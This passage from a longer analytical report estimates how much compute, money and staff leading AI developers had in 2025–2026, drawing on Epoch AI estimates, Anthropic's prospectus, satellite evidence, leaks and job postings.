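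Anthropic would then have had 68% of OpenAI's compute for about 50% of the money, which is possible if it paid about $1.17 per H100e-hour and OpenAI paid $1.60. A discount of about a quarter is plausible because SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by Epoch, estimates that an hour on Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less to provide than an hour on Nvidia's GB200. But if Anthropic paid the same price as OpenAI, it had only about 870,000 H100e, near the bottom of Epoch's interval. These calculations also assume that the figures in the press report and the prospectus include the same costs, which may not be true.

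22V Research (2026), which advises investors, added up Anthropic's announced deals and got a higher figure of 2 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026. The firm warns that its timing could be imprecise, and an announced deal can take a long time to become a working data centre, so this is weak evidence against the 1.4 gigawatt figure.

### What a data centre looks like from outside

Analysts can use satellite images to check such figures without relying on memos or bills. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the fans, chillers or cooling towers that remove it usually stand on the roof or next to the building. An analyst who recognises the type of cooling unit can look up how much heat one unit removes and multiply by the number of units to get a rough upper limit on the site's power. Permits can provide another limit. Builders often need them to install gas turbines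 or backup generators, and the applications may state how much power these produce.

Images from different dates show when the walls went up, when the roof closed and when the cooling units arrived, but not how many chips are inside. Builders also install spare cooling units and generators, so a simple count of them tends to overestimate the site's power use. The analyst then has to subtract the power used by everything except the chips. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws roughly twice as much power in total as its chips do alone.

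Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, is an example of how to estimate the number of chips at a site from its power. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had over 600 megawatts of IT power in late 2025. In Epoch's model, a Trainium2 chip needs about 871 watts, so 610 megawatts would run 700,000 of them. Each has about two-thirds of the 8-bit speed of an H100, and Epoch's total for the campus is 470,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Amazon has another large site in Mississippi, with around 200,000 H100e, and at least one analyst attributes that site to Anthropic too.

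The two sites suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e in Trainium chips alone. If its total was only 870,000, its Nvidia and Google chips came to between 170,000 and 370,000 H100e. That is possible but seems low for a company that rented significant numbers of both. The evidence from the sites is therefore more consistent with Epoch's estimate of 1.19 million, and with the idea that Anthropic got its compute at a discount.

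Epoch AI used Project Rainier to infer how many Trainium2 chips existed in total, and its estimate was almost 80% too high. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its chip-sales data records that Epoch cut the figure from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million after Amazon published its own volumes. The error may have come entirely from extrapolating from the campus to the world total, so the estimate for the campus itself could still be right.

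The estimate for SpaceXAI depends more on construction dates than on power. SpaceX has disclosed most of its chip numbers. Colossus 1 held about 276,000 H100e, and Colossus 2, also near Memphis, received 110,000 Blackwell chips, or about 278,000 H100e, in each of its first two phases. Epoch AI estimates that the first phase was running by October 2025 and the second by April 2026. Its satellite-based model still showed only the first phase in January 2026, so Epoch gives a one-in-three chance that any of the second was running at the end of 2025. If the second phase had been complete by then, SpaceXAI's total would have been over 40% higher. Including about 61,000 H100e from other sites and cloud companies, Epoch's central estimate is 635,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 587,000 to 787,000.

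SpaceX later stated that the two sites had a combined capacity of 1.0 gigawatt on 31 March 2026. Based on Epoch's figures for watts per chip, Colossus 1 and one phase of Colossus 2 need about 580 megawatts of IT power, and a second phase raises this to about 830. If SpaceX's figure includes cooling, it fits two phases well, with overheads of about 20%, whereas a single phase would require overheads of about 70%. This supports Epoch's date for the second phase, but doesn't rule out that some of those chips were already running in December.

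### Laboratories inside Google and Meta

Google and Meta own their chips, and their suppliers' sales give a fair idea of how many. The difficulty is to find out how many each company's AI laboratory gets. Epoch AI calculates it like this, in H100e at the end of 2025:

| Step | Google DeepMind | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the parent owned | 4.98 million | 2.31 million |
| Share that was running | 69% | 74% |
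| Chips running | 3.42 million | 1.72 million |
| The laboratory's share (90% interval) | 46% (32–67%) | 52% (33–81%) |
| Chips rented for the laboratory | not modelled | 0.09 million |
| The laboratory's compute (90% interval) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) |

The entries are central estimates from a simulation, so they don't multiply together exactly.

Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's computing capacity for machine learning went to Google Cloud in 2025. The cloud half includes some of DeepMind's compute, because businesses use DeepMind's Gemini models through Google Cloud. Epoch multiplies each half by DeepMind's share of it and adds the results. If DeepMind has 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, it has 46% of the total.

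Those two percentages involve a lot of guesswork. For the cloud half, Google Cloud had up to 2 million H100e, and Epoch reasons that Google probably needed less than 1 million of them to serve businesses, because it sold them less AI than OpenAI or Anthropic did. For the internal half, Alphabet's spending on shared research suggests a large share for DeepMind. SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepMind's training took around 40% of all Google's compute. But training isn't part of Google Cloud, so 40% of the total would be 80% of the internal half. DeepMind also runs models for consumers, which could use up the rest, leaving nothing for advertising, maps or translation. One of these figures must be wrong, or they measure different things.

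Meta has disclosed even less. In mid-2025 some commentators guessed on a podcast that recommending posts and advertisements used 50–60% of Meta's chips, and SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the chips Meta added that year went to the new laboratory. Epoch calls its own range "pretty rough". The evidence is slightly better for 2024, when Meta announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training its most advanced models. That cluster was about 15% of Meta's AI compute at the time.

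If Google published DeepMind's exact share and it was 46%, the interval for DeepMind would narrow from 1.01–2.55 million H100e to about 1.2–2.1 million. For Meta, an exact share of 52% would narrow the interval from 0.61–1.64 million to about 0.8–1.3 million. Knowing each company's exact share would improve these estimates more than a perfect count of the chips in its data centres.

### Which project had the most?

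Epoch AI's estimates for all five developers, in H100e, are:

| Project | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's memo |
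| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | SpaceX's filings and satellite images |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a slightly different figure for SpaceXAI, 615,000, which leaves it in fifth place.

OpenAI has the highest central estimate for 2025, but its lead over DeepMind is small compared with the uncertainty. By a rough calculation, DeepMind had about a 4 in 10 chance of having more compute than OpenAI. This assumes that each estimate is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that the errors are independent. A 90% interval on a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(2.185/1.251)/3.29, or 0.17, for OpenAI, and 0.28 for DeepMind. The standard deviation of the difference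 is √(0.17² + 0.28²), or 0.33. The logarithms of the central estimates differ by only ln(1.743/1.583), or 0.10.

By the same calculation, Meta's laboratory had about a 3 in 10 chance of having more than Anthropic, and Anthropic had about a 1 in 12 chance of having more than OpenAI. Epoch AI is more confident that Anthropic trails OpenAI, and considers it almost certainly well behind. The difference is probably because the calculation assumes independent errors. OpenAI published its own capacity and wrote the memo about Anthropic, so if one figure includes cooling, the other probably does too, and correcting both would leave the ratio much the same. Epoch AI similarly warns that overlapping intervals in its estimates of who owns Nvidia chips don't necessarily put the order in doubt, because the companies' figures depend on the same estimate of Nvidia's total sales.

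The assumption is more reasonable for DeepMind and OpenAI, because the main uncertainty about DeepMind is its share of Google's chips, which doesn't affect OpenAI.

Public data therefore give a better estimate of these projects' scale than of their ranking. Each of the five very probably had between half a million and 2.6 million H100e. Epoch AI points out that a laboratory with 1 million could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. The central estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100e. The world had perhaps 12 to 16 million in operation, depending on how long installation takes, so the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

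Growth rates are even less certain. Anthropic's compute appears to have grown 5.7-fold in 2025, the fastest growth in the table, but some of that may come from a change of method. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2024 figure from spending and its 2025 figure from power, and the two methods disagree for Anthropic. If the 2025 figure were instead the 870,000 H100e that Anthropic's spending would buy at OpenAI's prices, the growth would be about 4.2-fold, slightly less than OpenAI's 4.5-fold.

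### Research and inference

A project's total compute includes the chips that serve its customers, which don't directly help it build its next model. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Half of Epoch's central estimate of OpenAI's total compute is about 870,000 H100e. Final training runs use only part of the research share. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, so a regulator who saw only the compute used to train released models would miss most of the compute spent on research.

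Anthropic's prospectus gives a more recent split, based on spending. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Free access accounted for up to another 7%. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, up from about 51%.

This makes the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI smaller. If Anthropic's research share at the end of 2025 was about 60%, between the two figures, and chips were divided in the same way as money, Anthropic had around 710,000 H100e for research. That is 82% of OpenAI's 870,000, although Anthropic had only 68% of OpenAI's total. The order at the top could also change, because Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's research expenses, with little confidence, that DeepMind used something like 1 million H100e for research alone.

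The division of compute between research and customers isn't fixed, either. Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool, and its prospectus describes customer demand as exceeding its available compute. It could quickly move chips from customers to research, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for future chips. A project's current research share therefore partly reflects its choice of how much of its capacity to use now.

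"Research" and "inference" also overlap. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write code, the chips are doing inference, but the spending counts as research. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes, also consists largely of inference. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses only 5–20% of a chip's theoretical peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. For measuring capacity, it is more useful to distinguish compute for customers from compute for the project's own work.

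### Chinese developers

Epoch AI's estimates of compute by user don't yet include any Chinese developer. Epoch explains that its researchers know the US industry better and believes the five US developers had the most compute.

Estimates for China as a whole support this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of chips were smuggled into the country through 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. That implies all Chinese companies together have about 2 million H100e, not much more than OpenAI used by itself. The total is very uncertain because the amount smuggled is very uncertain. Epoch's evidence includes mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

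Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries, so China's total computing power is a poor guide to how much any one developer can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to learn how Chinese companies get around its restrictions, the US government needs to require sellers of compute to identify their customers, or adopt a similar measure.

Job advertisements reveal a little about individual projects. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* found that the start-up Moonshot was hiring someone to buy cloud computing, that MiniMax wanted engineers to help build its own data centres, and that DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia. These posts suggest that Chinese start-ups are moving from renting computing power towards owning it, but they don't show how many chips any of them has.

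### How quickly the figures age

The world's AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. An estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore badly out of date by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than all the compute OpenAI had nine months earlier.

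Epoch AI has no formal forecast for the end of 2026, but it has tracked some of the changes. By the middle of the year, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e, with around 1.1 million left for SpaceXAI after the Colossus 1 deal. Google had also agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips, about 280,000 H100e, from October. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* cites other forecasters who expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If they were right, Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI. The prospectus isn't enough to confirm this because, as Tom's Hardware notes, it omits Anthropic's capacity in gigawatts and the share of each type of chip.

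The H100e is also becoming a less reliable unit. It measures arithmetic speed, but a model working on a long task also depends on how much memory each chip has and how fast data moves between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an index that Epoch built for this kind of inference. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold on the index but only 2.6-fold in 8-bit speed. Nvidia's GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e and its H200 as one, but on the index a GB300 equals eight H200s.

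Two projects with the same number of H100e can therefore differ greatly in how many long tasks their models can handle at once, depending on the age of their chips. The index also has errors, because it ignores differences in software. When Epoch tested it by running the model Kimi K3 on GB300 chips, the chips produced only about half the predicted output.

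## How much money does a project have, and how much of it goes to AGI work?

Chips, electricity and researchers all cost money, so a project's finances limit how far its capacity can grow. Public evidence about those finances improved sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 18 November, You reported that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) puts the same item at $9.9 billion, from an amended prospectus that Anthropic had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about two weeks earlier. You's figure almost certainly comes from that filing.

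It can also be used to check an older leak, The Information's report that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 at $18.8 billion, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that this was $14.4 billion more than a year earlier. Anthropic therefore spent about $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and would have had to spend another $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter to match the leak. If spending grew steadily from the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, the fourth-quarter figure would be about $2.6 billion, so the leak looks accurate to within a few per cent.

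OpenAI's figures still come mostly from leaks. The company sent the SEC a draft prospectus in June 2026, but did so confidentially, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public that month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but it can also spend that money on rockets and satellites.

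### Five figures for one company

News reports on how much money an AI company has may refer to its valuation, the funds it has raised, its multi-year spending commitments, its revenue run rate, or its research and development spending. For Anthropic, the largest of these figures is more than a hundred times the smallest.

| Figure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at its listing price in November 2026 (market price) | $1 trillion, its target for a listing, as of June 2026 (leaked) |
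| Money raised | $141.1 billion by 30 September (filed), then about $79.4 billion from its listing (reported) | $11 billion in the first part of its latest round (reported) |
| Commitments | $900.9 billion over many years (filed) | About $50 billion for compute in 2026 (cited by Epoch AI) |
| Revenue run rate | $81 billion at 31 October (filed) | About $40 billion, from third-quarter revenue (leaked) |
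| Research and development | At least $5.9 billion on compute alone in the first half of 2026 (estimated from the filing) | About $19 billion in 2025, including about $8 billion on compute (reported) |

### Valuation

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. It reflects what investors expect the company to earn, and it can change overnight while the company's resources stay the same. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 18 November, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The next day they opened at $111.50, for a value of about $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic had no more chips or researchers than the day before, and it received no extra money because it had already sold the shares.

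Safe Superintelligence is a more extreme case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024. That September, when it had about ten employees and no product, it raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025 the reported valuation was $32 billion, and the company still had no product. Investors were betting on Sutskever and what his team might discover.

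The company had raised about $3 billion by then. Epoch estimates that OpenAI paid $1.70 an hour for each H100e in late 2025. At that price, $3 billion would rent about 200,000 H100e for a year, with nothing left for salaries. Mistaking the company's $32 billion valuation for its budget would give a figure of over 2 million H100e, which is more than Epoch's central estimate for OpenAI.

Valuation affects how much money a project can raise next. Anthropic got about $79.4 billion from its listing by selling about 5% of the company. At a tenth of the valuation, it would have had to sell about half of the company to get the same amount.

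### Money raised and money committed

A company's spending can differ greatly from the amount it has raised. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, and at the end of September 2026 it still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the company "has spent very little money". Customer payments covered most of Anthropic's costs in 2026, so most of the money it had raised was still available for compute and staff.

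Reported totals can also include money that never reaches the company. Epoch AI records large share sales by employees and other existing owners alongside ordinary funding rounds, and warns that the company gets nothing from these sales. Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders.

Some investors are also suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic and also sell it computing power. If Google invests $10 billion and Anthropic spends it on Google's chips, Anthropic does get the chips, but an analyst who added the investment to the chip contract would count the same $10 billion twice.

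Commitments are promises to pay, often for data centres that are not yet built. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The amended prospectus gives a slightly earlier total of $895.4 billion, with about $70 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $378 billion from October 2027 to the end of 2030, or roughly $116 billion a year over that second period. The other half is due after 2030, mostly by 2045.

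The $70 billion is the most useful of these amounts for estimating capacity. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute at its third-quarter rate, so existing contracts alone would probably raise its spending by about three-quarters within a year. Short-term rentals could add to this. The payments after 2030 depend much more on whether Anthropic can still afford them.

Published totals differ because they cover different dates and contracts. Anthropic blacked out the total in its October filing, so MarketWatch added up the separate deals and got as much as $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion over a decade from a confidential draft, about 80% of which Anthropic would have to pay whether or not it used the capacity. Even the $895.4 billion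 figure leaves out a plan to spend another $125–150 billion on Google's chips, because that deal has no fixed dollar amount, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

### Revenue

A run rate is a short period's revenue scaled up to a year, so for a fast-growing company it depends heavily on the period. Anthropic had revenue of about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, multiplied by four, gives a run rate of $68 billion, and by the end of October Anthropic put its run rate at $81 billion. All three figures can be correct because they are based on different periods. The run rate is the best guide to what a company can afford now, but only if its customers keep paying at that rate. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose by 47% that quarter,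 after more than doubling in the quarter before.

OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, according to press accounts that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) summarises. This is a run rate of about $40 billion a year, which is consistent with the "over $40 billion" in Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) from August.

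OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. Investor.bg's *Какво се крие зад финансите на OpenAI и Anthropic преди предстоящите IPO-та*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Anthropic counts what customers pay for its models through cloud companies as revenue, and that OpenAI doesn't. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20. Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while a company that counted only its own share would report $80 of revenue, though both would end up with the same $80.

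Counting partner fees as revenue probably doesn't explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Tom's Hardware calculates that partner fees and marketing together took about 19% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If all of that were partner fees, and the share stayed the same, subtracting them would leave Anthropic with third-quarter revenue of about $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

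A company with lower revenue can still spend more. OpenAI's reported operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, so its costs were about $20.9 billion. The loss matches OpenAI's "adjusted" margin of −109%, which suggests that the loss figure leaves out some costs. Anthropic's adjusted profit, which excludes items such as pay in shares, was $2.5 billion, so its costs on that basis were about $14.5 billion. If the two companies adjust their accounts in similar ways, OpenAI spent over 40% more than Anthropic, despite having much lower revenue. Investors paid for what OpenAI's revenue didn't cover, and OpenAI can keep spending like this only while they are willing to fund it. Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised the first $11 billion of its latest round at a lower valuation than it had wanted.

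### Research and development

Spending on research and development measures capacity better than the other four figures, because it excludes most of the cost of serving customers. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $19 billion of this reportedly went to research and development, including about $8 billion for research compute. That $8 billion is half of OpenAI's reported cloud bill, which is consistent with the even split between research and inference that Epoch AI found. Much of the other $11 billion presumably went to staff, including as shares, which count as an expense but don't use cash.

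Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of this had nothing to do with research. It came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as investors valued Anthropic more highly, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss under accounting rules. Its operating expenses were $34.5 billion, and more than half went to compute and infrastructure.

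Outsiders can break down spending in more detail for two smaller Chinese developers, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax, because the prospectuses for their Hong Kong listings include official accounts. Epoch AI compared the two companies with Anthropic, separating spending on research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, though it couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), an Awesome Capital blog post based on Epoch's data, reports that compute took between 57% and 70% of spending at each of the three companies. Research compute alone made up 58% of Zhipu's spending in the first half of 2025.

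China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If compute is the largest cost in projects of such different sizes, a project's spending is mostly another measure of its compute. An analyst who treats spending and compute as separate evidence of capacity would count much of the same thing twice.

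Forecasts of research spending are weaker evidence. According to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Investor.bg, OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028 and to lose $85 billion that year. Research compute spending would have to grow about 2.5-fold each year to reach $121 billion from $8 billion in 2025. This isn't implausible, since You finds that OpenAI's total compute spending has been tripling annually. But OpenAI prepared the forecast for investors, and it can spend that much only if they agree to cover the losses.

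### Google's research budget

Google DeepMind publishes no comparable figure. The nearest substitute is the $16.76 billion that Alphabet spent on "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, which is 12% less than OpenAI's reported $19 billion. At first sight, OpenAI spent more on research, but Alphabet's figure includes some spending on things other than AI research and may omit AI work that Alphabet charges to Google Cloud or its consumer products.

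A dollar buys Google more compute than it buys OpenAI. OpenAI rents most of its chips, so it pays for the chips, the building and the electricity, plus the cloud company's profit. Most of the chips are Nvidia's, and their price includes Nvidia's profit. Google designs its own chips, the TPUs, and runs them in its own data centres. It still pays manufacturers and partners such as Broadcom, but it avoids the cloud company's and Nvidia's profit margins on the TPUs it uses itself.

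By a rough calculation, $8 billion rents about 540,000 H100e for a year at $1.70 per H100e-hour. If Google's costs were 44% below that price, in line with SemiAnalysis's estimate of the TPUv7's cost advantage over the GB200, the same $8 billion would pay for about 960,000 H100e.

Suppose all of the $16.76 billion went to AI research, and compute made up 42% of it, the same share as at OpenAI. Google would then have spent about $7 billion on research compute, and would have got more compute than OpenAI if its cost per H100e was at least 12% lower. If only 80% of the money went to AI research, Google's cost would have to be at least 29% lower. Both reductions are well within the 44% advantage, but the compute share is a guess, and in 2025 Google was also using older TPUs whose advantage may have been smaller. The calculation supports Epoch's estimate that DeepMind had about as much compute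 as OpenAI, but it doesn't show which had more.

The timing of costs also makes the comparison harder. A company that rents chips records the cost as it uses them, while a company that buys them pays at the start and spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects them to last. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. So most of what Alphabet spends on such a site in the year it opens won't appear in that year's research expenses. Alphabet's capital spending does include that money, but it also includes chips that Google will rent to other companies, such as Anthropic.

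### Turning money into chips and people

Money increases a project's capacity only once it has bought something, and buying compute takes a long time. Anthropic usually orders its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. During 2025, when its revenue run rate was still growing from $1 billion to $9 billion, it therefore had to order much of the capacity it used in the third quarter of 2026. Demand then outgrew those orders, and Anthropic's own prospectus confirms the shortage. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its April memo to investors, described Anthropic's earlier caution as "underestimating how fast demand would arrive".

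Anthropic dealt with the shortage by buying $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than under its long-term ones, so its spending grew faster than its compute. Total compute spending rose 78%, from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third. If the short-term compute cost twice as much per chip, and Anthropic had bought none in the second quarter, its computing power grew by only about a third. Anthropic hasn't published the real price difference, so an outsider can't tell how much of You's fourfold annual growth in spending reflects more chips.

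Short-term contracts work only if someone else has already installed the chips. Anthropic didn't have to wait for a data centre to be built when it rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX, but the deal added nothing to the world's supply of chips. New supply also requires electricity. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades that its data centres need, but someone still has to build them. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

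The $79.4 billion from Anthropic's listing would be enough to build and equip about two gigawatts of data centres, slightly more than OpenAI's stated capacity at the end of 2025. If Anthropic had ordered that capacity on the day of the listing, it would have arrived between November 2027 and May 2028, given the usual lead time.

For a company in this position, money isn't the immediate constraint. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) draws this conclusion from Anthropic's expansion, and it is supported by the fact that Anthropic had $132 billion on hand while it was short of chips. Money could become a constraint for the industry later. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital investment than their operations bring in. For Google, this is the first time in its 22 years as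 a public company. These companies build many of the data centres that AI projects rent, so if lenders and shareholders stopped covering the difference, even projects with plenty of cash could run short of compute.

Anthropic's staff has grown more slowly than its compute spending, even though hiring can be faster than building. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, 170% more than a year earlier, while its quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure had risen by 382%. Some of that difference may be deliberate, since Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. But experienced researchers are also scarce, and most of the best ones already work for a rival that will pay heavily to keep them.

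## How many people work on a project, and how able are they?

Anthropic's prospectus gives an official count of its staff, which outsiders rarely get for a leading project. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. For most other projects, analysts have to estimate staff numbers from executives' remarks, leaks, online profiles and author lists. Even an exact headcount includes recruiters, lawyers and sales staff, and it doesn't measure how able the researchers are.

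### Counting employees

Executives' statements about headcount can be very accurate. Contrary Research reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put its staff at about 950 in November 2024. That is within about 1% of the number Anthropic later filed for the end of December. Companies make such statements only occasionally, so Epoch AI fills the gaps by assuming that staff kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. It also warns that a headcount in today's news may be months old.

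Official filings are precise but may define staff in an unexpected way. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's 2016 tax form, which lists 52 "individuals employed in calendar year 2016". Epoch's database dates this count to 31 December, but the form includes everyone who worked there at any point in the year, so fewer may have been employed on that date.

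Epoch AI looks for counts of full-time, permanent staff, which leave out contractors, so a company that outsources its data labelling looks smaller than one that employs the labellers itself.

Commercial data firms estimate headcounts largely from LinkedIn and similar profiles. Some employees have no profile, some leave an old job on theirs for months, and colleagues may write their employer's name in different ways, so the estimates can be far off. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* gives this OpenAI subsidiary 464 employees in December 2025. Three months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about 4,500, according to Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026). Revelio's other figures also look suspect, because they show more open jobs (558) than employees and a shrinking workforce in 2024. Revelio probably matched only the profiles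 that use the subsidiary's legal name. Other commercial counts have been much too high. Some implied that OpenAI had about 7,400 employees in September 2025.

Unlike a headcount, the author list of a technical report shows who worked on a particular model. But each project decides who counts as an author. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model credits data annotators and compliance staff as well as researchers, and marks the names of people who have left. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 authors, many of whom can only have made small contributions. This method can't be used for projects that don't publish author lists.

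Anthropic's prospectus provides a check on earlier counts of its staff. It implies that the company had about 1,960 employees in September 2025, since the 5,300 it had a year later was 170% more. The last column below assumes steady growth between the known dates.

| Source | Count | Implied by Anthropic's own figures |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2024 | 950 | Just under 940 |
| Contrary Research, "as of 2025" | 1,097 | 940 in January, about 2,500 in December |
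| The Information, page updated 18 May 2026 | About 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Anthropic's filing, 30 September 2026 | 5,300 | 5,300 |

The count of 3,000 comes from Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information. It would have been right in early March, and Contrary Research's count of 1,097 would have been right in late February 2025. Both are probably just out of date. Anthropic's staff grew by about 9% a month, so a three-month-old count is about 22% too low.

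### Who builds the models?

Anthropic has published the best available split between technical and other staff. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* summarises a study by the company in which technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of its workforce over a year. If those shares applied at the end of September 2025 and September 2026 respectively, Anthropic's technical staff grew from about 1,200 to about 3,000. The 3,000 is an upper limit on the number who build models, because it also includes engineers who work on Anthropic's apps and internal systems.

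There is no comparable split for OpenAI. Dear Hueman relays a leaked plan to reach about 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. If OpenAI grew steadily towards that target, it had about 6,600 in September, a quarter more than Anthropic, but this figure is inferred from the plan rather than counted. OpenAI publishes statistics about its "researchers", but its *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the word to anyone in the research organisation, including project managers and people who build infrastructure, and doesn't give their number.

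Press and commercial counts suggest that Google DeepMind had roughly 6,700 people in September 2025. Epoch AI cautions against comparing DeepMind's headcount with OpenAI's, because many of OpenAI's employees do support work that other parts of Google do for DeepMind. DeepMind may therefore have had more people building models than either rival. But not everyone at DeepMind works towards AGI, and other Google divisions do some of the company's work on AI products.

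Analysts can also use job requirements to distinguish people who build AI systems from other staff. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a machine-learning classifier that picks out jobs that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. It excludes jobs that only involve using AI tools. CSET ran the classifier on US job postings from January 2010 to February 2026. Analysts could use the same approach to estimate the share of builders among one developer's vacancies, but not among its existing staff.

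### What job postings show

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the postings of leading developers in early March 2026. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the largest category was sales and related work.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
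| Helping customers adopt AI (part of the above), March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

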